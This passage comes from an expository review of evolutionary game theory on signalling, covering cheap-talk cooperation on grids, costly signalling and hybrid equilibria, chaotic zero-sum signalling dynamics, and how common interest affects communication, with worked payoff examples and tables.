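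Song and colleagues noted that the game allows eight strategies, since a player chooses one of two signals and one of two responses to each signal. They expected that adding the other four would make the dynamics more complex but not change the main result. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* by running the grid model with all eight.

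Cooperation now survived in harder dilemmas. It was high up to an r of about 0.3, compared with about 0.15 for the smaller set, provided γ was no more than about 0.25. With r at 0.02 and γ at 0.06, four strategies formed a new cycle:

- Conditional cooperators invade unconditional defectors.
- Unconditional cooperators replace conditional ones.
- Suspicious cooperators invade unconditional cooperators by defecting on anyone who signals.
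- Unconditional defectors invade suspicious cooperators, who cooperate with anyone silent.

A suspicious cooperator stays silent, cooperates with others who are silent, and defects on everyone else. This strategy is a secret handshake in which silence is the signal, though Song and colleagues call it counterintuitive. It is the same as conditional cooperation with signalling and silence swapped, so the paper's mathematical analysis, which assumes that payoffs matter very little, treats the two strategies alike.

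This also explains why strategic defectors were no longer the main defectors in well-mixed populations. In the four-strategy model, everyone who cooperates also signals, so a population of signalling defectors leaves no unused signal for a handshake. In the full model, suspicious cooperators can invade such a population by staying silent. Conditional cooperators can use the signal to invade silent defectors, but γ reduces their payoff and not that of unconditional defectors. Unconditional defection therefore became the dominant strategy in well-mixed populations.

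With the larger strategy set, cheap talk alone still couldn't sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population, and conditional cooperators still helped displace defectors on the grid. With r at 0.2, strategic defectors still suppressed cooperation when γ was 0.1, and cooperation still recovered when γ reached 0.18. But cooperation survived under a wider range of conditions than results from the smaller set had suggested, and silence played a part that those results hadn't shown. At a γ of 0.02, up to seven strategies coexisted.

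Some of the cooperation on the grid did not depend on messages. With r at 0.02 and γ at 0.15, only the two unconditional strategies remained, and cooperators survived by clustering together. The harder dilemma, with r at 0.2, gives better evidence that costless messages can sustain cooperation, because cooperation collapsed when γ was high enough to eliminate the strategies that respond to messages.

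These models also give the signal part of its meaning in advance. If the signal and silence were interchangeable, a player who stays silent and always cooperates would do as well as one who signals and always cooperates. In the model, the silent player loses γ from its payoff, because the definition of an intuitive strategy assumes that signalling goes with cooperation. The four-strategy model builds in more of the signal's meaning, since its only strategy that responds to messages treats the signal as a sign of cooperation. If the missing strategies are added, silence can come to indicate cooperation instead, but the two messages are fully symmetrical only when γ is zero. Santos and colleagues, by contrast, start with signals that have no meaning.

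### Why some random behaviour helps

Mutation was rare in both of these grid models. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept all eight strategies and varied how often players switch to a random one, from 1 in 100,000 updates to about 18 in 100. They used networks of 2,500 players with about four neighbours each and drew r and γ at random between 0 and 0.3.

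On square grids, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones) and random networks, average cooperation peaked when about one update in 1,000 was random. At higher rates, cooperation fell, then rose towards one half as behaviour became almost entirely random. That rise doesn't show whether signals help, since random strategies cooperate half the time anyway.

Too little exploration can leave a population stuck in defection. Suppose everyone is an unconditional defector and γ is 0.1. A single conditional cooperator loses γ to reasoning in each of her four interactions and gains nothing, for a total of −0.4. Her neighbours earn 0 and have less than a 2% chance of copying her when they compare payoffs. Two adjacent conditional cooperators each earn 0.9 from the other and lose 0.3 with their remaining three neighbours, for a total of 0.6. A defector who compares payoffs with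 one of them will almost certainly copy her. Cooperation can therefore start easily once two conditional cooperators appear side by side, but this seldom happens when exploration is very rare.

In simulations that began with universal defection, with r at 0.02 and γ at 0.1, the population kept defecting at the lowest exploration rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, large, slow waves of cooperation alternated with long periods of defection. At 1 in 1,000, defection ended sooner and cooperative clusters still had time to grow. Conditional cooperators formed the edges of these clusters and shielded the unconditional and suspicious cooperators inside. The clusters collapsed when the suspicious cooperators had exploited the others too much. At rates of 1 in 100 or higher, random switching broke up the clusters before they could grow large.

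The best rate probably depends on the size of the network. At the same mutation rate, a grid of 2,500 players has one sixteenth as many mutations per round as a grid of 40,000, so it's more likely to get stuck in a uniform state. Exploration may therefore help partly because it compensates for the small networks used here.

Exploration barely helped in well-mixed populations. It was harmful in scale-free networks, where a few players have many neighbours and cooperation was almost universal without it. On the grid, it failed to sustain cooperation when the dilemma was too hard or reasoning reduced payoffs too much.

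### Signals in repeated group games

Individuals who meet repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by responding to past behaviour. *Signalling boosts the evolution of cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Martinez-Vaquero, Santos and Trianni, 2021) found that combining such responses with signals sustained cooperation less well than signals alone. Its model extends the one in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015), where individuals in a group can respond to whether enough of the others have signalled.

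Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 100 individuals who repeatedly play in groups of nine. Joint effort is sometimes useful and sometimes wasted. When it is useful, at least five members must cooperate, at a cost of 1 each, for anyone to benefit. Each member then receives 10/9 for every cooperator in the group. Individuals can signal in either condition, at no cost or a small one, and can cooperate or defect depending on whether more than half the group signalled. Signals have no preset meaning, so some successful strategies signal when effort is useful and others signal when it is wasted, with the same effect on who cooperates.

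Without signals or memory, the population defected unless effort was almost always useful. Remembering whether the last round had enough cooperators increased cooperation somewhat. Signals increased it much more, even at a cost of 0.3 per signal. When individuals had both, cooperation was lower than with signals alone but higher than with memory alone, because a new type of opportunist appeared. These opportunists used signals to tell when effort was useful, but cooperated only if the previous round had too few cooperators. A population of them cooperates in only about half the rounds where effort is useful.

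These opportunists did well when the group needed five or fewer cooperators and declined when it needed seven or more. They nearly disappeared when individuals remembered how many of the others had cooperated, instead of whether the group had reached the threshold. Either unconditional defectors or players who relied on signals took their place, depending on how many others had to cooperate.

This doesn't mean that signals solve the prisoner's dilemma in groups. Once enough others are cooperating, a player who contributes 1 gets back 10/9 from her own contribution, so she gains slightly by cooperating. Players mainly need to know when effort is worthwhile and whether enough others will make it, so the game is closer to a Stag Hunt with a hidden state of the world. In groups of 18 with the same total return on effort, she would get back only 10/18 and would do better to defect. Martinez-Vaquero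 and colleagues found that larger groups favoured less cooperative strategies, and that defection took over everywhere when the return was low enough.

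## Do signalling costs make honest communication stable?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a handshake fails because a defector can send the same signal as a cooperator at the same cost. Honest signals might last longer if misleading ones cost the sender more or benefited her less. Economists and biologists developed this idea separately in the 1970s. In their games, the sender has a hidden type, such as her ability or need. Receivers want to treat the types differently, but senders of every type want the same favourable treatment.

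### A degree and a begging call

In Michael Spence's 1973 job market game, workers know how able they are, but employers don't. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner 2013) uses a version with two types of worker. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A level e of education costs the less able worker e and the able worker e/2, and makes neither more productive. Employers pay a worker what they expect her to be worth.

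Suppose able workers get education level e* and less able workers get none. Employers then pay educated workers 2 and the rest 1. Getting the same education would raise a less able worker's wage by 1 but cost her e*, so e* must be at least 1 to deter her. Education also raises an able worker's wage by 1 but costs her e*/2, so she keeps getting it as long as e* is at most 2. Any level from 1 to 2 therefore supports a separating equilibrium, in which education reveals ability perfectly. There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gets education and employers pay everyone the average.

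In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game (1991), a chick is either needy or healthy, and its parent can't see which. Suppose food raises a needy chick's chance of survival by 0.9 and a healthy chick's by 0.4, and giving it up lowers the parent's by 0.3. Parent and chick share half their genes, so selection on each of them gives the other's survival half the weight of its own. The parent gains 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 by feeding a needy chick and loses 0.1 by feeding a healthy one. But a healthy chick gains 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 from food, and a needy one gains 0.75. If begging lowers a chick's own chance of survival by between 0.25 and 0.75, only needy chicks beg, and the parent does best to feed those that do.

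In Spence's game, both types of sender gain equally from the signal but it costs one type more, while in Maynard Smith's game the cost is the same but one type gains more. Either difference can deter dishonest signalling. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that extravagant traits such as the peacock's tail are honest for this kind of reason. Biologists call this proposal the handicap principle, and its usual form holds that when interests conflict, signals can be honest only if they carry a significant cost.

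At that cost, honest begging may leave both chick and parent worse off than no begging. Suppose half of all chicks are needy and begging costs 0.25, the lowest cost that keeps it honest. Begging then gains a chick 0.25 on average and the parent 0.0125. If no chick begged and the parent fed all of them, the chick would gain 0.5 and the parent 0.025. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann drew attention to such cases in 1997 and, as Huttegger and Zollman report, thought it would be odd for evolution to lead from the better state to the worse one.

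Quanta Magazine (2013) presents this as a general feature of stable honesty, but it depends on how common need is. If only one chick in ten is needy, a parent who can't tell which chicks are needy does best by feeding none. On average, the chick then gains 0.05 from honest begging and the parent gains 0.0025, while neither gains anything from silence.

Individual learners can also reach the equilibrium in which no one signals. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025), agents learned to play the Sir Philip Sidney game by reinforcement, and within a range of parameters most of them settled on giving the resource without a signal. This majority was smaller near the edge of the range.

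### The cost of lying and the cost of honesty

Honest signals are costly in both games because their cost is tied to the cost of false ones. The same call costs a healthy chick as much as a needy one. Education costs an able worker half as much as a less able one, so education that costs the less able worker at least 1 costs the able worker at least 0.5.

In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) distinguish the cost of signalling honestly from the cost of exaggerating. In their simplest example, a sender can advertise any quality up to her true one at no cost, but advertising more would kill her. Everyone then advertises her true quality, and the threat of a cost keeps signals honest even though no honest sender incurs it. They also prove that with a smooth cost function, honest signals can have almost no cost, provided the cost rises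 sharply enough when a sender exaggerates.

Whether real costs have this shape depends on where they come from. The black throat patch of a male sparrow signals fighting ability and costs very little to grow. Other birds can test the signal by starting a fight, so a bird with a misleading patch risks attack. A peahen can't test a peacock's genetic quality before she mates, so the tail itself has to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals will use low-cost signals when their interests coincide or when receivers can check the signal, and costly ones otherwise. They use the same reasoning to explain how human speech can be honest even though a lie takes no more energy to say than the truth.

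Receivers that punish bluffing respond to the signal they think they see, so a misread patch can start a harmful fight even if every sparrow is honest. Selection should then favour signals that are easy to read accurately. However, penalties imposed by receivers may last longer than production costs. A peacock that could grow the same tail with fewer resources would benefit, and a series of such savings could undermine the signal. A sparrow, by contrast, can't reduce the penalty for bluffing, because other birds impose it. This explanation assumes that receivers keep punishing bluffers even when doing so means a fight.

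*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, a general analysis from 2023, finds that the cost of an honest signal at equilibrium does not affect whether honesty is stable. That cost can even be negative, meaning that an honest sender benefits from sending the signal whatever the receiver does. The handicap principle is therefore false as a general rule if it is read as the claim that honest signals must be costly to send. Honesty instead requires that a sender who exaggerates would lose more than she gains.

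### When lying is cheap but not free

Suppose 30% of senders are high types and the rest are low types. Any sender gains 1 if a receiver accepts her. The signal costs high types 0.1 and low types 0.4. A receiver earns 1 for accepting a high type or rejecting a low one, and nothing for a mistake.

Full honesty is impossible here. If only high types signalled, receivers would accept everyone who did, and a low type could gain 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by signalling too. A separating equilibrium needs a signalling cost of at least 1 for low types. But the game has a hybrid equilibrium in which high types always signal, low types signal with probability 3/7, and receivers accept those who signal with probability 0.4 and reject those who don't.

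Among 100 senders, all 30 high types signal, and so do 3/7 of the 70 low types, which is another 30. Half of the signals are therefore true, and a receiver earns ½ on average from a signal whether she accepts or rejects it. A low type who signals gains 0.4 × 1 and loses 0.4, so she does as well as one who stays silent. A high type gains 0.4 and loses only 0.1, so she strictly prefers to signal, and nobody can do better by switching strategy alone.

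The table compares this equilibrium with two others. For the separating equilibrium, the signal's cost rises to 1 for low types and stays at 0.1 for high types.

| Average payoff | Nobody signals | Hybrid | Separating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High type | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Low type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

In the hybrid equilibrium, a signal raises the probability that the sender is a high type from 30% to 50%, and silence lowers it to zero. Signals carry about 0.28 bits of information about the sender's type, roughly a third of what fully honest signals would carry. Receivers don't benefit from this information, because bluffing rises until trusting a signal is no better than ignoring it. High types gain because receivers sometimes accept them.

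### Which equilibrium does a population reach?

Wagner reduced Spence's game to a few strategies to study how such populations change. Workers never buy education, always buy the level e*, or buy it only if they have high ability. Employers either pay everyone the average or treat education as proof of ability. If e* is between 1 and 2, pooling and separation are both strict equilibria, so both are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. If e* is below 1, pooling remains stable, but a hybrid equilibrium replaces separation.

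Pooling is this stable partly because the model allows only a few rules. An employer who paid the average to uneducated workers and 2 to educated ones would do as well as other employers as long as nobody bought education. If half the workers are able and all employers drifted to this rule, an able worker would gain ½ − e*/2 by buying education, which is positive whenever e* is below 1. The same kind of drift that undermines an inefficient convention with an unused message can therefore undermine pooling, but only where education costs too little for signalling to be fully honest.

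The hybrid equilibrium behaves differently from the other two. When e* = 0.5 and half the workers are able, half of the less able workers get education at equilibrium and half of the employers trust it. If more of the less able start getting it, education becomes a poorer sign of ability, and trusting employers do worse than the rest. As trust declines, education stops being worthwhile for less able workers and fewer of them get it, which makes it a better sign again, and trust recovers. Without mutation, this cycle never dies out. Workers who never get education disappear quickly, and the population then circles the equilibrium at a distance that depends on where it started. For small cycles at these values, Wagner's equations imply that one circuit takes about 50 units of model time.

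Nothing pushes the circling population towards or away from the hybrid equilibrium, so even a slight change to the dynamics could make it spiral inwards or outwards. Huttegger and colleagues report that a small enough mutation rate makes it spiral inwards, so the hybrid equilibrium becomes asymptotically stable. The same happens in the Sir Philip Sidney game. In a finite population, chance keeps pushing the population away from equilibrium, and agent-based simulations show large swings around the hybrid values.

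Wagner also considered the best response dynamics, in which a few individuals at a time switch to whichever strategy does best against the current population. When half the workers are able, we can calculate the basins of attraction under these dynamics exactly from Wagner's payoffs. The next table shows the share of starting populations that reach the informative equilibrium, and the rest end in pooling.

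| Cost to less able workers (e*) | Informative equilibrium | Starting populations that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hybrid | 94% |
| 0.5 | Hybrid | 69% |
| 0.9 | Hybrid | 41% |
| 1.1 | Separating | 27% |
| 1.5 | Separating | 11% |
| 1.9 | Separating | 2% |

A higher cost makes the signal more reliable but harder to establish, because able workers have to bear it too. Education is worthwhile for them only if more than a share e*/2 of employers trust it. That threshold is one employer in twenty when e* is 0.1 and three quarters of employers when e* is 1.5.

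In Wagner's simulations with the replicator equation, too, more starting populations end up at or circling the hybrid equilibrium than reach separation. The same is true when workers can choose between a low-cost level of education that allows only the hybrid and a higher-cost one that allows full honesty. If two levels both allow full honesty, the lower-cost one has the larger basin of attraction.

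Huttegger and Zollman found much the same in the Sir Philip Sidney game in 2010. In the cases they studied, honest signalling was the only evolutionarily stable state, yet pooling was the more likely outcome. In some of these cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signalling. Pooling can be a serious obstacle even when parent and chick are genetically identical and so have no conflict, especially if need is very common or very rare. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that costs high enough to keep signalling honest also make it harder to explain how honest signalling first evolved.

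Tests that start from random populations also favour honest signalling, because those populations already contain all the rules in varying proportions, whereas a population that has never used the signal starts close to pooling.

In 2013, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger argued that partial honesty solves both the problem of origin and the problem of expense. Quanta Magazine reports that in their results partial honesty is stable for low-cost signals as well as costly ones, and that simulated populations can reach it. This state, called a hybrid equilibrium, is stable under the evolutionary dynamics but is not an evolutionarily stable strategy in Maynard Smith's sense. Huttegger and colleagues say that experiments and field studies generally find costs too low for the handicap principle, which gives the argument some empirical appeal. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle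 and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) points out that models like Maynard Smith's show only that the handicap principle could work in theory.

Low costs alone don't establish that a real signal is at a hybrid equilibrium. The sparrow's patch also has a low cost, but Lachmann and colleagues attribute its honesty to penalties for bluffing. Small populations may even signal honestly much of the time with no costs at all. How often senders bluff is a better test. Penalties that deter every bluffer should leave almost no false signals, while a hybrid equilibrium requires some senders to keep bluffing and receivers to believe only some signals.

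### Cooperation as the signal

In some models the costly signal is itself an act of cooperation. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, describe a group whose members can each provide a benefit to all the others, for example by sharing food or helping with defence. Providing it costs a high-quality member c and a low-quality member a larger amount, c′. Nobody would provide it if doing so had no further consequences, but each member also chooses an ally, prefers one of high quality, and can see who has contributed.

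Being chosen is worth s. If a share p of the group is of high quality and only those members contribute, each of them attracts 1/p partners on average and gains s/p. Honest cooperation is a strict equilibrium if

c < s/p < c′.

With s = 1, c = 2 and c′ = 5, the equilibrium requires high-quality members to make up between 20% and 50% of the group. If they are rarer, contributors attract so many allies that low-quality members gain by contributing too. If they are more common, contributors attract too few allies to cover the cost of contributing. The equilibrium can also exist when c is zero or negative, which fits the argument that honest signals need not be costly to the sender.

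Gintis and colleagues leave out hybrid equilibria because Selten had shown that mixtures are never evolutionarily stable in games with separate roles. Wagner's results show that this is not enough reason to exclude them, since a hybrid equilibrium can still attract most starting populations.

### Costly signals without hidden quality

Costly signals can also evolve together with cooperation when there is no hidden quality to reveal. In a model Mohammad Salahshour proposed in 2019, each signal starts with no meaning and has a fixed cost that is the same for everyone. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simplifies this model and applies it to three games. Each of 1,800 agents inherits a probability of sending each of 100 signals, and a rule for whether to cooperate with a partner who sends a given signal.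 In the 2019 model, the response also depended on the agent's own signal. Signals cost up to 0.5. Agents meet at random, those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and mutation alters signals and responses separately.

The table gives the payoffs. Snowdrift has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game, since each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's move.

| Payoff to a player who | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
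|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Defects on a defector | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, almost everyone came to cooperate, and the population settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals. In the other two games, cooperation survived but defection was more common. Most meetings paired a cooperator with a defector, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. No signal held its advantage for long, so the dominant signals kept changing.

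These changes follow a sequence like the one that destroys costless handshakes. While a signal is rare, agents seldom meet it, so a tendency to cooperate with its senders does them little harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a sender loses 1 or 2 points compared with defecting. If one meeting in a thousand involves the signal, the average loss is at most 0.002 points, and the tendency can build up by mutation and chance. Sending the signal then becomes advantageous, especially for defectors, and it spreads. Once it is common, agents who cooperate with its senders lose a lot, and selection removes them. The signal loses its value and another replaces it. The share of cooperation can therefore stay fairly steady while the meaning of each signal keeps changing.

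A signal's cost has only a limited effect on this process. A defector gains 4 points when her partner cooperates instead of defecting, so she does better sending even the costliest signal than a free one if it raises the chance of cooperation by more than one eighth. Abolhasani and colleagues found that a signal's average payoff after costs was usually a better predictor of how common it was than its cost. Salahshour suggested that costs may even help some signals. Agents send costly signals less often, so cooperative responses to them can build up more easily.

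The three games don't give equally strong evidence that signals sustain cooperation. With these payoffs, a Snowdrift population without signals would settle at one third cooperation, and in the Stag Hunt cooperation would spread without signals from any starting point above one third. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the three in which cooperation would always disappear without signals. It is also the only one in which Abolhasani and colleagues' simplest mathematical approximation, which treats signals and responses as statistically independent, failed to sustain cooperation. To reproduce the simulations, they had to include the correlations that arise when a signal is rare and relatives inherit both signals and responses, or when similar agents live close together.

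Cooperation rose substantially in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift when 1,600 agents on a grid interacted only with their neighbours. Signals also lasted longer on the grid, because neighbours tended to respond to them in the same way. Even without a grid, a higher reward for mutual cooperation made it more common in the prisoner's dilemma, while very strong selection made exploitation more effective and increased mutual defection.

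The costs in this model don't make the signals honest. A given signal costs everyone the same, and in the prisoner's dilemma a defector gains more from a partner's cooperation than a cooperator does, so any cost high enough to deter defectors would also deter cooperators. The handicap argument requires honest senders to have lower costs or greater gains than dishonest ones.

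## Can signals inform when no informative equilibrium exists?

Signalling costs give some senders a reason to be honest. If signals are free and every gain for the receiver is a loss for the sender, no sender has such a reason, and the static theory predicts that senders will send either no signals or uninformative ones. But this prediction applies only if the population reaches equilibrium.

### Wholly opposed interests

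One example is a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. The receiver gets 1 if the number of her act matches the state, −1 if it is the next number up (with 1 following 3), and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoff is the negative of the receiver's. In state 1, for example, the receiver wants act 1 and the sender wants act 2.

A receiver who ignores the signals earns 0 on average, and a sender who always sends the same signal can hold her to 0. The receiver must therefore earn exactly 0 at equilibrium. If some signal made one state more likely than another, act 2's expected payoff after that signal would be the probability of state 2 minus the probability of state 1, and the other acts would follow the same pattern. The three payoffs would sum to 0 without all being 0, so at least one would be positive, and the receiver could earn more than 0 by choosing that act.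 Signals therefore carry no information at equilibrium.

Away from equilibrium, things look different. Suppose senders and receivers take turns to switch to their best reply, starting from a perfect code.

| Last to switch | States in which senders send A, B, C | Acts that follow A, B, C | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Senders | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −1 |
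| Receivers | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Senders | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | −1 |
| Receivers | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Senders | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | −1 |

One more switch by the receivers restores the first row. At every stage each signal identifies the state exactly and so carries 1.58 bits of information, even though the meaning of A changes from state 1 to state 3 to state 2. Senders can escape exploitation only by changing the code, and once receivers adapt, they can read the new code as easily as the old one.

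### Why the chase need not end

Populations usually change more gradually than this. Wagner (2012), in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning*, studied a zero-sum signalling game with payoffs resembling rock-paper-scissors, under the two-population replicator dynamics. The populations did not converge, and the information carried by the signals varied as their meanings shifted. In mixed populations, a signal usually carries less information than in the table. If 60% of A signals came from state 1 and 20% from each of the other states, A would carry 0.21 bits.

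For the payoffs above, we can prove that the population never settles. There are 27 sender rules and 27 receiver rules, and each rule's proportional growth rate is its payoff minus its side's average. The payoffs of the 27 sender rules add up to zero because together they use every signal equally often in every state. The same is true of the receiver rules. If the senders' average payoff is W, the receivers' is −W, so the growth rates add up to −27W for senders and +27W for receivers. These sums cancel, so the product of all 54 shares never changes.

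That product is greatest when all the shares are equal, so a population that starts anywhere else cannot reach the even mixture. No rule can die out either, because the product would then fall to zero. A weighted version of the product excludes the remaining equilibria.

A population that never settles might still move in a regular cycle. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains that in rock-paper-scissors without signals, the replicator dynamics cycle around the equilibrium, but some orbits become chaotic once ties slightly favour one player. One numerical test for chaos marks the points where an orbit crosses a chosen slice of the space of populations. The points form clear curves if the motion is regular and scatter if it is chaotic. Another test measures how fast two orbits that start almost identically move apart. *Coupled Replicator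 Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* applies both tests to the zero-sum version with unequal ties, and finds regular orbits from some starting points and chaos from others. Wagner found the same type of chaos in his signalling game.

Huttegger and colleagues mistakenly describe his result as a "strange attractor". An attractor draws in populations from nearby, but here a disturbance that changes the product puts the population on a different path for good, so there is no state or set of states to which it returns.

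Neither side benefits from the information in the long run. No rule's share of the population can shrink towards zero, so every sender rule must earn the senders' average over a long enough period. The mean payoff of the 27 rules is always 0, so that average is also 0, which is what both sides would earn if the signals meant nothing.

Mutation is a more serious difficulty. It evens out the shares, so the product rises until they are all equal. Even very weak mutation therefore eventually leaves the signals in this game meaningless, though this may take a while. Departures from the even mixture halve about every 690 units of model time when the population is near that mixture and 0.1% of individuals mutate per unit.

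Work on rock-paper-scissors suggests that this doesn't carry over to every nearby game. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) found that mistakes can suppress chaos and lead players to equilibrium, but that the dynamics can also be chaotic with mistakes. *Coupled Replicator Equations* likewise reports that when the game is only nearly zero-sum, learners who gradually forget may reach equilibrium or stay chaotic.

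### How much common interest do signals need?

Most conflicts are less complete than this. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measure common interest by comparing how the two players rank the acts. With three acts there are three pairs to compare in each state. If the players disagree about d pairs on average across the states, common interest is

C = 1 − d/3.

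C is 1 if the sender and receiver rank the acts identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed. With three equally likely states, C can take ten values. For example, if they disagree about the order of two pairs of acts in one state, two in another and none in the third, d is 4/3 and C is 5/9.

For each value of C, they generated 1,500 games with free signals and random payoffs from 0 to 99, and looked for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depend at least partly on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C but didn't reach 100% even when C was 1, because in about one in nine games the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for signals.

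C is a better predictor of whether signals can inform than of how much they inform. The most informative equilibrium found at each level of C became more informative as C rose. But some equilibria were quite informative even at the lowest levels, and one game with high common interest had an equilibrium that conveyed only 0.03 bits. How much each player's favourite act varies with the state also matters. If the receiver's varies little, she can usually manage without signals. If only the sender's varies little, moderate common interest may be enough for a compromise.

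Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, then used the replicator dynamics to see where populations end up. They ran 1,000 random starts in each of 1,500 games at each of ten levels of C, for a total of 15 million runs. They counted communication as present if acts carried more than 0.001 bits about the state after 1,000 units of time. The share of runs with communication again rose steadily with C, and across the ten levels its correlation with the share of games that have an informative equilibrium was 0.999. So over games in general, the static analysis is a very good guide to where communication evolves, and the exceptions are concentrated at the lowest levels of C.

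### Reversed preferences

Some informative equilibria exist even when C is 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed this example, in which each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders in every state. Suppose senders send A in state 1, B in state 3, and A and B equally often in state 2. Suppose also that receivers respond to A with act 1, and to B with act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 the rest of the time.

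A receiver who knew that the state was 1 would choose act 3 and earn 6. But after signal A, there is a one-third chance that the state is 2, where act 3 earns her nothing. Act 3 is then worth 4 on average and act 1 about 4.67, so the ambiguity of A protects the sender from act 3. In state 2, the sender earns 2 from either signal and so has no reason to stop mixing them. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state.

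This equilibrium is fragile, since receivers could answer B with act 1 as well, at no loss, and their acts would then carry no information. C also understates the players' common interest, because act 1 gives both of them nearly their best payoff in state 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found informative equilibria under a stricter measure too, but they don't claim that any exist in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A C of 0 is therefore a weaker condition than Wagner's.

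Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report communication in about ten thousand of half a million simulation runs with C at 0, or 2%. (Their design implies 1.5 million runs at that level, which would put the share under 1%.) None of these runs settled at an informative equilibrium. The lowest C at which any run did so was 0.22.

Most of them ended in a lasting cycle instead. In one game, senders use B in state 1, A in state 3, and a mix of both in state 2. Receivers respond to B with act 3, and to A with either act 1 or act 2. When fewer senders use A in state 2, A becomes a better sign of state 3, so receivers switch to act 2, which in state 3 is best for them and worst for senders. But act 2 is best for senders in state 2, so more of them start sending A in that state, and receivers switch back to act 1. Throughout, A reliably rules out state 1, and the information stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits.

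However, this cycle has an informative equilibrium at its centre. Given the game's payoffs, neither side would gain by switching if senders used A 38% of the time in state 2 and receivers chose act 2 in response to A 63% of the time. The population circles this point much as populations circle a hybrid equilibrium in a costly signalling game. So the cycle is evidence that signals can inform without the population reaching equilibrium, but not that they can inform when no informative equilibrium exists.

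Other runs looked chaotic. In one, the signals identified the state perfectly about half the time, and this continued for at least 60,000 time units. The perfect signalling depended on rules that became extremely rare and then recovered. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith treated any share below one in ten billion as extinct, the perfect codes no longer appeared. No real population could preserve such rare rules without mutation. When the simulations included mutation, no run with C at 0 kept any communication.

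### A small population that is mostly honest

Signals can inform outside equilibrium more robustly in small populations, where mutation helps. Huttegger and colleagues report Wagner's calculation for a game with free signals and two states, high (with probability 0.4) and low. Each cell again gives the sender's payoff first.

| | Receiver chooses high | Receiver chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High state | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
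| Low state | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The receiver wants to match the state, while the sender always prefers high. If the signals reveal nothing, the receiver does best by always choosing low. She is then right 60% of the time and earns 0.6. The sender earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With honest signals, the receiver always matches the state and earns 1, and the sender earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

Honesty is not an equilibrium, because a sender who always sends the "high" signal earns 1. A receiver who trusts that sender earns only 0.4, so she would do better to ignore the signal. The only equilibria are pooling. Yet in a small population with strong selection and very rare mutation, Wagner found perfect signalling 57% of the time and a Nash equilibrium only 19% of the time. The population was in neither the remaining 24% of the time.

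Huttegger and colleagues explain this by the difference in payoff gains. Moving from pooling to honesty raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, whereas moving from honesty to deceit raises it by only 0.12. Everyone in this population plays both roles, so an individual's advantage is the average of its gains as sender and receiver. Receivers also gain 0.40 from honesty, so its average advantage over pooling is 0.40. A deceiver gains nothing extra as a receiver, so its average advantage over honesty is about 0.06. Selection therefore favours the move from pooling to honesty more strongly than the move from honesty to deceit.

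The first honest mutant, however, has no such advantage. Suppose all residents send A and always choose low. The mutant sends A in the low state and B in the high state, and responds accordingly. The residents ignore its signals and it learns nothing from theirs, so both it and the residents average 0.54 across the two roles. It gains only when it meets another honest individual. But a deceiver among honest individuals averages 1 from the start, while the honest individuals average about 0.94.

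The Moran process with strong selection gives the following chances that a single mutant takes over.

| Population size | Honest mutant among these residents | Deceiver in an honest population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 10% |
| 100 | 6% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 6% |

A larger population makes it harder for honest mutants to get started but hardly affects deceivers, as with handshakers and mimics in the prisoner's dilemma. These are only two of the possible transitions among 16 joint strategies, so the 57% can't be calculated from the table, but the table shows why the effect fades. Huttegger and colleagues note that as the population becomes very large, the process approaches a form of the replicator dynamics that leads to no information transfer in this game.

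### Senders who exaggerate

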